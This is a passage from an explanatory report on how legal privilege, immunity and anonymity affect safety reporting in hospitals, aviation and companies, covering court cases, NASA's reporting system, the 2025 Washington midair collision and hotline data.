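Jones can therefore find out much of what happened, but not why the hospital thinks it happened or what it decided to change. The analysis may matter even more to someone who falls on the same ward a year later. It could be the best proof that the hospital knew about the danger, but that patient's lawyer will not see it either.

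### When a state requires the same report

Courts took years to reach the rule that the Kentucky justices applied to Jones. Luvetta Goff died from complications of elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and a surgical nurse wrote an incident report that day in the hospital's evaluation system. The surgeons argued that the report was privileged because it was in that system. Justice Scott's opinion in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) rejected that argument because Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident reports, but only three of the six justices who heard the case adopted his reasoning. The two dissenters thought that a document should stay protected for as long as it stayed in the system. They argued that hospitals would stop using the system if judges could search it whenever a patient sued, and that a patient whose hospital had failed to write a required report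 could demand that it write one.

In 2016 HHS warned that some hospitals seemed to be keeping legally required records only in the protected database and then refusing to release them. Others, it said, put a copy there and destroyed the original. The department said that neither practice makes the records privileged, because the privilege does not cover records that another law requires, wherever the hospital keeps them.

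Later that year the Kentucky court adopted a middle position in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), a suit by the husband of Eva Louise Agee, who died after keyhole surgery. Under Justice Keller's opinion, a judge has no reason to look inside the protected system if the hospital proves it met its state reporting duties. If it can't, the judge reads the documents privately and releases the information a state report would usually contain. Keller rejected the dissenters' remedy from *Tibbs* because they had not explained whom a patient should ask for the missing report, or how a court would enforce the demand.

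This arrangement gives hospitals a good reason to write the required reports properly, but it also makes a patient's access to records depend on how much reporting her state requires. In *Dowling*, the cruise ship case, the court had been more sympathetic to compulsory reviews than to voluntary ones. Congress did the opposite, protecting the voluntary work and leaving the compulsory records open. That makes sense if the aim is to get hospitals to write what they otherwise wouldn't, since they have to write the compulsory reports anyway.

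### Florida opens the files

In November 2004, more than 80% of Florida's voters approved Amendment 7, which added to the state constitution a patient's right to see a hospital's records of "any adverse medical incident". The right covers acts that "could have caused" injury, so it includes near misses, and it extends to incidents involving other patients. The amendment was meant to remove the limits that legislators had put on access to a doctor's or hospital's history of mistakes. The following year, Congress passed its own Act with the opposite policy.

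Both laws were at issue in the case of Marie Charles, who suffered a severe neurological injury that her family blamed on Southern Baptist Hospital. The hospital released the reports it had filed with the state and two internal reports about her, but withheld its reports about other patients as patient safety work product. The parties tried to drop the case the day before the Florida Supreme Court was due to hear it, but the court refused because the question affected the whole state. Justice Pariente sided with the family in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). She wrote that Florida law required hospitals to keep such reports, that the state constitution let patients see them, and that a hospital could not cancel that right by choosing where to store them.

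Lower courts have since narrowed the ruling. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), a state appeals court protected a report that a hospital employee wrote twelve days after the birth of a boy later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. Unlike the reports in *Charles*, this one had gone to the safety organisation and did not describe the kind of serious injury that Florida hospitals must report to the state. The court held that federal law overrode Amendment 7 for such a document. The court asked the Florida Supreme Court to review the question, but the case settled, according to *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023) by the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group that supported the family. In 2023 the same appeals court protected a report about a visitor who slipped and fell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall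 Report Protected From Discovery* (2023).

After *Charles*, Troy Parks warned in the American Medical Association's *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery* that a lack of protection can "stifle the sharing" of incident reports. Comparing the number of reports in Florida before and after 2004 might not reveal this effect. Florida law requires hospital staff to report serious incidents to a risk manager within three business days, so staff could file as many reports as before but make them blander.

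### Where the law stands in 2026

Outside Florida's special rule for patients, hospitals have been winning the argument that a document can be privileged even if they did not create it solely for the safety organisation. In *BayCare* the Eleventh Circuit found no sole-purpose requirement in the Act, contrary to what many patients' lawyers had claimed. A hospital may also use the material for its own risk management or staff discipline, as long as it meets its duties to the state with separate records.

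In July 2025 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the federal privilege in *Boyle v. Main Line Health*, which concerned a hospital's review of a baby's delivery. The National Law Review reports that the judges called the documents a "quintessential example" of patient safety work product. The hospital had claimed protection for another report under a Pennsylvania statute, but the court limited that protection, according to Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms PSQIA Privilege, Limits MCARE Protection in Boyle Decision*. In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network*, New York's first appellate decision on the federal Act, the court ordered the hospital to disclose the disputed documents, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026).

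A formal analysis is now fairly secure from discovery in most of these courts if the hospital writes it for its safety organisation and keeps it apart from its required records. A nurse's first report after an accident is much less secure. She can't easily tell in advance whether a court will protect it, which weakens any effect the privilege might have on what she writes.

### Did hospital staff become more candid?

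Judges who favour the privilege usually assume that it works. In a case about a hospital's error-reporting system, the Iowa Supreme Court reasoned that confidentiality lets staff "feel comfortable reporting any and all safety concerns", as quoted in the American Medical Association's *Iowa's highest court says error-reporting document is confidential*. This guess is reasonable, and *Bredice* rested on it in 1970.

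In *State Medical Peer Review* (1999), the health lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared the strength of each state's peer review protections with how often its hospitals reported disciplinary action against doctors to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register. If protection makes reviewers franker, hospitals in strongly protected states should catch and discipline more bad doctors. She found no sign that they did, and she described the protections in her subtitle as "High Cost But No Benefit".

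Disciplinary reports are a crude measure of candour, though. A hospital generally has to report a restriction on a doctor's practice only if it lasts more than 30 days, so a committee can avoid reporting by choosing a shorter one. A frank discussion that ends in retraining never reaches the register. Her comparison is evidence against the claim that strong privileges lead to tougher discipline, but it is weak evidence of whether a nurse will admit to a near miss.

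For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the HHS inspector general's reviewers identified cases of harm in Medicare patients' medical records and checked whether hospital staff had reported them internally. Staff had reported about 14%. Hospital administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not recognising the event as something they should report. The patients were in hospital in October 2008, just before HHS issued its final rules under the 2005 Act, so the study can't show whether the federal privilege helped. But most states already protected peer review, and a privilege can't get an event reported if nobody recognises it as an error.

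In *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (2006), Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors and found similar attitudes in both countries, even though Canadian doctors face a much milder malpractice system. If fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle to honesty, the Canadians should have been clearly more willing to admit mistakes. Gallagher and his colleagues suggested that medical culture might matter more than the law. However, they asked about telling patients, which is harder than filling in an internal form, and what doctors say in a survey may differ from what they do.

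The one visible success of the federal privilege is that hospitals use it. In a 2019 review of patient safety organisations, the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. The second figure reflects the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to take part, and the inspector general did not compare their patients' injuries with those at other hospitals. The inspector general also listed uncertainty about the legal protection among the programme's problems.

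The Act may also address the wrong fear, since staff may worry more about being disciplined than about being sued. It keeps a nurse's report from the patient's lawyer, but her hospital can read it and, under the rule cited in *BayCare*, use it to discipline staff. The hospital may not punish her for reporting, but nothing in the Act stops it from punishing her for the mistake she reported.

### Doctors on the wrong side of a secret review

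Some doctors complain that secrecy protects dishonest reviewers as well as frank ones. A review committee may include competitors of the doctor under review, or people she has criticised, and its decision can end her career. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated a jury's verdict for Timothy Patrick, an Oregon surgeon whose business rivals had used peer review against him. If courts cannot see the records, a doctor in his position may struggle to prove that the reviewers' stated concern for patients was a pretext.

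Tara Loux, the surgeon in *BayCare*, ran into this problem. The hospital group dismissed her after surgical errors, and she alleged discrimination. To prove it, she wanted the files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge worried that she could not make her case without them. After the appeals court told him to reconsider, he reviewed the files privately and ruled that they were privileged (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data*, 2024).

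The appeals court answered that she had other ways to find the evidence. She could question the people who had dismissed her and ask about other surgeons' errors, because the fact that an error happened is not privileged. If the hospital quoted the files to justify treating her differently, it might lose the privilege over them. The judges added that any privilege makes some cases harder to prove, and that Congress had accepted this.

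This reply is strongest when the hospital needs the files for its own defence. It is weaker when the hospital can rely on a manager's testimony that the other surgeons' errors were less serious, because Loux would have no documents to challenge that testimony. The 1986 law handles this problem better in one respect, since it protects reviewers from damages only if they reasonably believe they are improving care and give the doctor a fair procedure, and its immunity does not cover civil rights claims. The 2005 privilege has no similar condition.

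### England's safe space

England gives this kind of privilege to an investigator rather than to hospitals. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, independent since October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, studies selected incidents to find lessons for the whole health service and does not decide who was at fault. It may not normally disclose what staff tell it, a protection the government calls a "safe space". The High Court can order disclosure if it decides the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

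The body publishes its findings, so patients and other hospitals can learn from them, but a use restriction generally prevents a claimant from using the published report to prove liability without the High Court's permission. The safe space does not cover the hospital's own records, including its incident reports and internal investigations. If Jones had fallen in an English hospital, the safe space would not have kept the hospital's root cause analysis from her lawyer.

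In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The move needed new legislation. Even if the law kept the body's work separate from prosecutions, a nurse might hesitate to confide in an organisation that could also prosecute her hospital.

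## How does aviation persuade people to report their own mistakes?

Fifty years ago, the American aviation regulator arranged for pilots to report their mistakes to a separate organization, because it thought they would report more readily to someone other than the regulator. England may soon do the opposite with hospitals by moving its confidential hospital investigator into the body that prosecutes them.

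On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

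The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA does research on aviation but can't fine a pilot or take away a licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and is still running.

### One pilot's report

Gabriel Accascina used to fly himself around California. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he describes how another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter the airspace around a busy airport, but the controller had told him to stay out. He flew through a corner of it without incident and reported himself to NASA.

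The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), sets out what happens to a report like his:

1. The pilot sends NASA a form, online or by post. It includes an identification strip with his name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. Those reports go with the names still attached.
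3. If the account is unclear, an analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot and ask questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot as proof that he filed. For an ordinary report it keeps no copy.
5. Analysts delete anything that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
6. If the report reveals a hazard that someone could fix, NASA may send an alert to the organisation responsible. It also publishes some reports in an online database and a monthly newsletter.

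Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The report is confidential while NASA has the strip identifying the pilot, and effectively anonymous after NASA returns it. A lawyer who then asked NASA for the report might learn what went wrong but not who reported it. Anyone can search the published reports, so protecting the pilot doesn't keep the hazard secret.

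### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation bars the agency from using a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. This use restriction alone would not help a pilot much if a controller had seen on radar that he had strayed off course, because the FAA could prove the violation without his report.

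So the circular adds a limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that he lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation in any enforcement action in the previous five years.
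- He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that he met the last condition. The immunity has a weaker legal basis than the use restriction, because the circular states that it does not have the force of law.

The immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed his mistake can spend half an hour on a form and avoid a suspension. The carmaker's engineer would gain nothing from such immunity, since she broke no rule by finding that the brakes were late and has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator.

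Because the system excludes accidents, it also avoids most of the cases that end up in court. If a pilot's mistake injures someone, he gets no immunity and NASA passes his report on with his name. The system therefore mainly handles events that hurt nobody, so no injured person needs the report as evidence.

### Why the number of reports is not the number of events

NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and it has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

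The number of reports does not show how often things go wrong. NASA says it gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. One area may appear to have more near collisions than another because its pilots know about the reporting system and use it. The promise of immunity probably also biases the reports towards violations that the reporter thinks someone else has noticed.

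A falling count is just as hard to interpret. When reports from American charter operators declined during 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for them, offered explanations including better safety and the end of the busy winter season. It also cautioned that employees might be reporting less, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). The foundation's later *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the decline an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Its 2,079 reports can't show which explanation is right.

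### Reports that the airline keeps

Most reports now reach NASA through an employer. NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, according to the *Supporting Statement* it prepared in 2025 to renew its permission to collect them. It expects about 107,100 of those, or 85%, to be forwarded by airlines' own systems.

Many airline employees report through an Aviation Safety Action Program. The airline, the FAA and usually a union agree on its terms, and a committee with a member from each reviews the reports and decides what to fix. According to *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (Gilbert, 2023), the FAA exempts issues reported under its voluntary programmes from enforcement. The exemption doesn't cover deliberate or criminal conduct.

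An airline can act on such a report faster than NASA can, because the airline knows which crew, aircraft and procedure were involved. But the airline then has a file of its employees' admissions, which the families of crash victims may want to see.

Federal law restricts what the FAA may do with its copy of a report. A 1996 statute lets the agency withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily if releasing it would discourage them from providing more. In 2012 Congress exempted reports from these programmes from public records requests to the FAA. Neither law expressly allows an airline to withhold its own copy from a court.

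Judges first faced the question of whether to protect pilots' safety reports from discovery after an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The families' lawyers asked for the airline's safety records, but the airline withheld 23 documents that came from its reporting programme. *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (Marcus, 1997) recognised a qualified privilege for such material, which a litigant could overcome by showing a strong enough need. The federal judge accepted that pilots might stop reporting if their reports could be used in lawsuits.

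Eleven years later another federal judge disagreed. In August 2006 a Comair crew in Lexington, Kentucky, tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The families wanted the airline's programme reports to help prove that lax safety practices had contributed to the crash. A magistrate judge ordered Comair to produce them. Comair objected, but Forester (2008) upheld the order in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006*.

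The FAA's rules on voluntary information limited what the FAA could disclose, but Forester held that they gave the airline no privilege. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) adds that he distinguished giving the reports to the families' lawyers under a confidentiality order from releasing them to the public. He also refused to follow *Cali* or *Tice*, the decision that shielded reports by American's consultants. Both predated the FAA's rules. Federal courts in Colorado in 2005 and New York in 2007 had also refused to find a privilege in those rules, so *Cali* is now more of an outlier than one side of an even split.

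John Prater, the president of the pilots' union, said the ruling had "the potential of destroying the program nationwide", according to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). Forester wrote that Comair's argument brought to mind "cymbals banging together very loudly". Comair handed over the reports in March 2008, and the regional airlines' association warned that the ruling threatened the programme's integrity, as AIN (2008) reported.

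The programme survived, although Prater had predicted its loss. Airline staff still file in large numbers without a reliable privilege, as the volume of reports that airlines now forward to NASA shows, though their reports may be blander than they would have been with one.

### Denmark changes its law

Danish air traffic controllers used to report very little. In 2000 the head of their association explained on national television that this was because a controller who reported a mistake risked prosecution and exposure in the press. Parliament changed the law the following year. The new law required pilots and controllers to report certain events and protected anyone who did so within 72 hours from punishment, unless the case involved an accident, gross negligence or something similarly serious. It also made it an offence to reveal who had reported.

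Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, including 20 in the first 24 hours. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

The change in reports of lost separation is the better guide to how much reporting the old law had suppressed. Total reports rose about 65-fold, but much of that increase came from events that controllers had probably never thought worth reporting. Reports of lost separation roughly tripled, and Danish controllers are unlikely to have suddenly begun making three times as many mistakes. But Denmark introduced compulsory reporting, immunity and confidentiality together, with a good deal of publicity, so its figures can't show how much each contributed.

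### Europe keeps the press out, and Canada lets a court in

EU Regulation 376/2014 later took a similar approach. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed events within 72 hours, and they may report anything else they consider a hazard. Authorities may not use the information to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and governments generally may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learned about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

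In January 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that the regulation makes information about reported occurrences confidential, and that neither the public nor the media has a right of access to it in any form. The broadcaster RTL Nederland had asked the Dutch government for information connected with Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. RTL wanted to know what the authorities had been told about the danger to aircraft there. The court found this confidentiality compatible with freedom of expression.

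The EU rule is stricter than NASA's practice of publishing accounts with the names deleted. Governments must still publish annual safety reviews, but these give combined figures, so a journalist can't use them to check whether officials ignored a particular warning. The secrecy therefore protects the officials who received a warning as well as the person who gave it.

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a different kind of record, a cockpit voice recording, in *Transportation Safety Board v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). An Air Canada jet landed short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm in March 2015. Everyone survived, and passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer, the airport and others. The safety board had the recording, which Canadian law makes privileged unless a court finds that the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege.

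A Nova Scotia judge listened to the recording in private. He found that it was relevant and reliable and would fill gaps in the pilots' memories, so he ordered the board to release it to the parties under strict confidentiality conditions. The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority held that judges need not reserve such orders for exceptional cases, as long as they weigh the privilege properly each time.

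Releasing reports might lead people to file fewer, but releasing cockpit recordings can't reduce their number, because the recorder runs whether or not the pilots want it to. Release could still make pilots more guarded with each other. The Nova Scotia judge doubted that a tightly controlled release would do so, partly because pilots have to talk to fly safely.

### Which protection does the work?

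A pilot in the United States who reports a mistake may benefit from immunity, confidentiality and an independent recipient for the report. In a court that followed *Cali*, the pilot might also benefit from a privilege.

Privilege seems to matter least in persuading people to report. Airline programmes have run for years without a dependable one, and NASA doesn't need one to protect reporters' names because it no longer has them. The 2005 Act gave American hospitals almost the reverse of aviation's arrangement, a privilege without immunity for the mistake, and there is little sign that it made staff more candid.

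An independent recipient does not seem essential either. Danish controllers reported to the company that employed them, and most American reports now go to an airline before they reach NASA. But in an airline's programme the union has a seat on the committee, which may partly serve the same purpose as an independent recipient. A private pilot has no such committee and no employer, so without NASA he would have to report to the agency that could suspend him. Accascina says he trusted NASA because it had no interest in assigning blame.

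That leaves immunity and confidentiality. NASA expects that removing reporters' protection from fines, licence action and discipline would cause "a significant loss of safety data". NASA runs the system, so its opinion is informed, but nobody has tested it by removing the protection. Confidentiality also shields reporters from punishment, because a manager can't punish someone he can't identify. Immunity from punishment by the regulator and the employer probably matters most for people reporting their own mistakes, but testing this would require changing one protection while leaving the others alone, and neither the Danish reform nor the American system did that.

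### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude over the Potomac's east bank had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing plane.

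In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' full analysis, which compares people's reports with instrument recordings made near the airport.

| Source and period | What it counted | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and planes | About 1.5 |
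| Radar, January 2018 to February 2025 | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of a plane using the airport | 5.6 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems, April 2023 to March 2025 | Alarms telling a crew to climb or descend, whatever set them off | About 15 |
| FAA risk-detection software, October 2021 to December 2024 | Planes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

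The periods and definitions differ, so dividing one figure by another would not give a reporting rate. Many of the 390 encounters were legal and perhaps harmless. But the voluntary reports clearly captured only part of the problem. They were still useful because they described causes that a radar track can't show, such as poor radio communication and the strain on a controller handling planes and helicopters at once.

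A near collision in the same area in 2013 had prompted a group of the tower's controllers to propose moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and they made further recommendations in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the proposal. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts, but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

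These proposals closely resembled dissent records. The controllers wrote them without a special privilege and sent them to the part of the FAA that could change the route. More candour would not have helped unless someone there had acted on it.

The FAA's software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, and investigators concluded that the reviewers had mostly been checking whether anyone had broken a rule. Aircraft can all follow the rules and still come dangerously close to each other, especially when the route itself is the hazard.

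Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. The Army did not take part in the main data-sharing programme. Its own system contained no near-miss reports from the area, although 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The investigators blamed limited access to data and the lack of any process for telling operators about such events. The FAA could have told a helicopter operator about an alarm without revealing which pilot had reported it.

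Controllers told investigators they were comfortable using their own confidential programme, where they had filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023. Yet some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final, and then described being harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. Challenging managers about unsafe practices can remain risky even when a programme makes it safe for staff to admit their own mistakes.

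The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to act on recommendations was part of the probable cause of the collision. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, accepted in May 2026 that the agency had the data, and told Congress that "it was a failure to translate that data into action", as quoted in the Miami Herald.

One crash can't show how often the FAA ignores good warnings, because when a warning leads to a repair, there is no crash to investigate. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts and credits its reports with helping to shape the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of flight, but it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents this work prevented. An agency that receives thousands of reports a month also can't investigate each one as if disaster were imminent. That excuse is weaker in the Washington case, where the controllers had identified the route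 and proposed a remedy.

The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026), which covers a National Academies committee's review of the airspace, reported that other hazards remain. The committee found that the tower's controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations in November 2026, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). It had found the same failure in recordings from the night of the collision.

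## What is gained and lost when reporters are anonymous?

The FAA specialist who waited until she retired to speak to investigators feared people inside her own agency. A privilege would not have helped her, because it keeps a document from outsiders but leaves it with the organisation. Reporting anonymously might have helped, but investigators could not then have interviewed her about what she had seen.

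Suppose the carmaker's engineer had sent her warning about the brakes through an online form that didn't ask for her name. Her manager would have learned about the fault, but he could not have punished her for reporting it unless he worked out who she was. After the crash, the cyclist's lawyers could have obtained the form as easily as her email, since leaving a document unsigned doesn't make it privileged. If a privilege had covered her signed email instead, the lawyers would not have read it, but her manager would have known who wrote it.

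Anonymity protects the reporter, while privilege protects the organisation. An anonymous hotline doesn't help a company that is worried about written evidence, and it may produce more of it. If an engineer is worried about her job, privilege gives her little protection, particularly as the company can waive it without asking her.

### Named, confidential and anonymous reports

The engineer could also report confidentially, for example to a safety office that knows her name and promises not to pass it on. Each choice has different drawbacks for her and for whoever has to act on the report.

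| Test | Named | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Depends on the law and the employer's restraint | Good while the recipient keeps the promise | Best, unless the details give her away |
| Follow-up questions | Easy | Easy for the recipient | Possible only if she comes back to answer |
| Checking the claim | Investigators know what she had access to and can ask for her data | The recipient can do the same | Investigators need other documents or witnesses |
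| False or repeated reports | Her reputation is at stake, and repeats are obvious | The recipient can spot repeats | One person can look like five |
| Later evidence | She can testify | She can testify if her name comes out | The report can show that the company received a warning, but nobody can question its author |

The last row matters to the cyclist. His lawyers could use an unsigned report to show that the company had notice of late braking, because notice depends only on what the company read. It would be harder to use the report to prove that the brakes were late. Courts generally don't accept an out-of-court statement as proof of what it says. They make an exception for what a company's own employee says about her work, but the lawyers would first have to show that an employee wrote the report.

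Signing a report can sometimes protect the person who makes it. To win a retaliation claim, the engineer would normally have to prove that her employer knew she had reported, and a signed report proves this. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, add that going public may deter an employer from retaliating, because the public can see how it treats the whistleblower. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% had suffered retaliation, and only four people had sought anonymity. But people who stay anonymous seldom become famous, so the sample almost certainly understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Beri and Baker also suspect that many were too distressed to weigh their options well.

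### How often do unsigned reports turn out to be right?

Companies that sell hotlines hold the largest collections of data on this question, and they have a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. A second vendor, Safecall (2026), reports that 56% of its cases were anonymous.

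These figures describe a typical organisation. Combining the anonymous shares that NAVEX gives for each type of complaint implies that only about 28% of all reports were anonymous. Organisations that receive very large numbers of reports evidently get most of them from people who give their names.

Investigators at the median organisation found 50% of named reports at least partly correct, compared with 34% of anonymous ones. The real difference may be larger, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports seem more likely to be closed for that reason.

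But some of the difference probably comes from what people complain about. Only 8% of data privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators upheld 74% of data privacy complaints overall. Of discrimination reports, 40% were anonymous and investigators upheld 32%. It is easier to confirm that someone sent a file to the wrong address than to prove why a manager refused a promotion. Of product quality and safety reports, the category closest to the engineer's warning, 18% were anonymous and investigators upheld 69%. A fairer test would compare named and anonymous reports of the same kind.

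The organisations also judged these complaints themselves, and upheld only 16% of those about retaliation. This could mean that employees are often mistaken or that employers rarely find against themselves. Even so, a company that threw away every unsigned report would lose many warnings that its own investigators would have confirmed.

### Five people saw the evaluation

An anonymous report protects the engineer only if its contents don't identify her. Suppose the carmaker has 3,000 engineers and receives this unsigned report: "The wet-road evaluation showed late braking, and the release meeting ignored it." The manager could narrow down the author like this:

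1. The computer system's access log shows that only five people opened the evaluation. With no other clue, each has a 20% chance of being the author.
2. The calendar shows that two of the five attended the release meeting. If nobody told the other three about it, each of these two now has a 50% chance.
3. The report contains an expression that one of the two uses three times as often as the other. Her chance rises to 75%.

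The manager can leave both engineers off the next project without proving which one wrote the report, so the one who didn't may suffer too.

Investigators used a similar method to find Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked a classified document to the news site The Intercept in 2017. Six people had printed the document, and an audit of their work computers showed that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and Winner was one of the two who later lost it.

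If the engineer leaves out the meeting, any of five people could again have written the report. If she also leaves out the evaluation, perhaps hundreds could have. But the meeting shows that people who could have delayed the release knew about the fault, and the evaluation lets an investigator check her claim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. This would hide her identity well, but a report containing only "braking fault, serious" would give her manager very little to act on.

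NASA avoids some of this by removing identifying details only after it has read a pilot's full account, and one pilot's mistake rarely stands out among thousands of reports a month. A carmaker's safety office receives far fewer reports, so one employee's report is easier to recognize.

Anonymity protects an engineer less if she has already objected openly. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organisation, and at least 83% eventually went to someone outside. If an engineer argues against a release at a meeting and a regulator then receives an unsigned complaint, her manager will suspect her first, even if nothing in the complaint identifies her.

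### Partial remedies

Some AI companies already promise anonymous reporting channels, as xAI does in the safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Investigators cannot ask follow-up questions through a simple anonymous form, so many hotlines offer two-way anonymous messaging. The reporter receives a case number and password, and can log in later to read and answer questions.

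This works only if she returns to her report. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, reporters returned to 31% of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% the year before but below the peak of 36% in 2019, so a follow-up question on most anonymous reports would have gone unread. Answering is also risky, because if the investigator asks whether she was at the release meeting, a truthful yes reduces the number of suspects from five to two.

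Another remedy lets a reporter prove that she works for the company without revealing who she is. One method uses a blind signature. Her computer generates a long random number and disguises it. The company checks that she is an employee and signs the disguised number. Her computer then removes the disguise without invalidating the signature. When she attaches the signed number to a report, the recipient can confirm that the company signed it for an employee. The company can't tell which employee, because it never saw the number undisguised. If each employee gets only one number, the recipient can also tell when the same person reports twice.

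That would stop a competitor or a prankster from posing as an employee, but it wouldn't show that the warning was true or that its author had seen the evaluation. A signature that proved she had seen it would again narrow the possible authors to the same five people. She would also have to trust a system her employer had set up.

She could instead go through an outside intermediary, such as a lawyer, who knows her name and relays questions and answers. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform. If the engineer hires her own lawyer, she holds the privilege over their conversations, whereas Upjohn held the privilege over its employees' conversations with company lawyers. Her lawyer can also judge whether her account is credible and warn her about details that would identify her.

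However, the lawyer costs money and knows who the reporter is. Courts don't always treat a client's identity as privileged. Other intermediaries may be less secure, since a court can order a hotline company to hand over its records, and hackers can steal them.

### Do companies with more reports face more lawsuits?

A company might still decide that receiving fewer reports of any kind is safer. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, note that managers may see a hotline as "a digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed in litigation". If that danger outweighed the benefits, companies whose employees reported more should later face more lawsuits.

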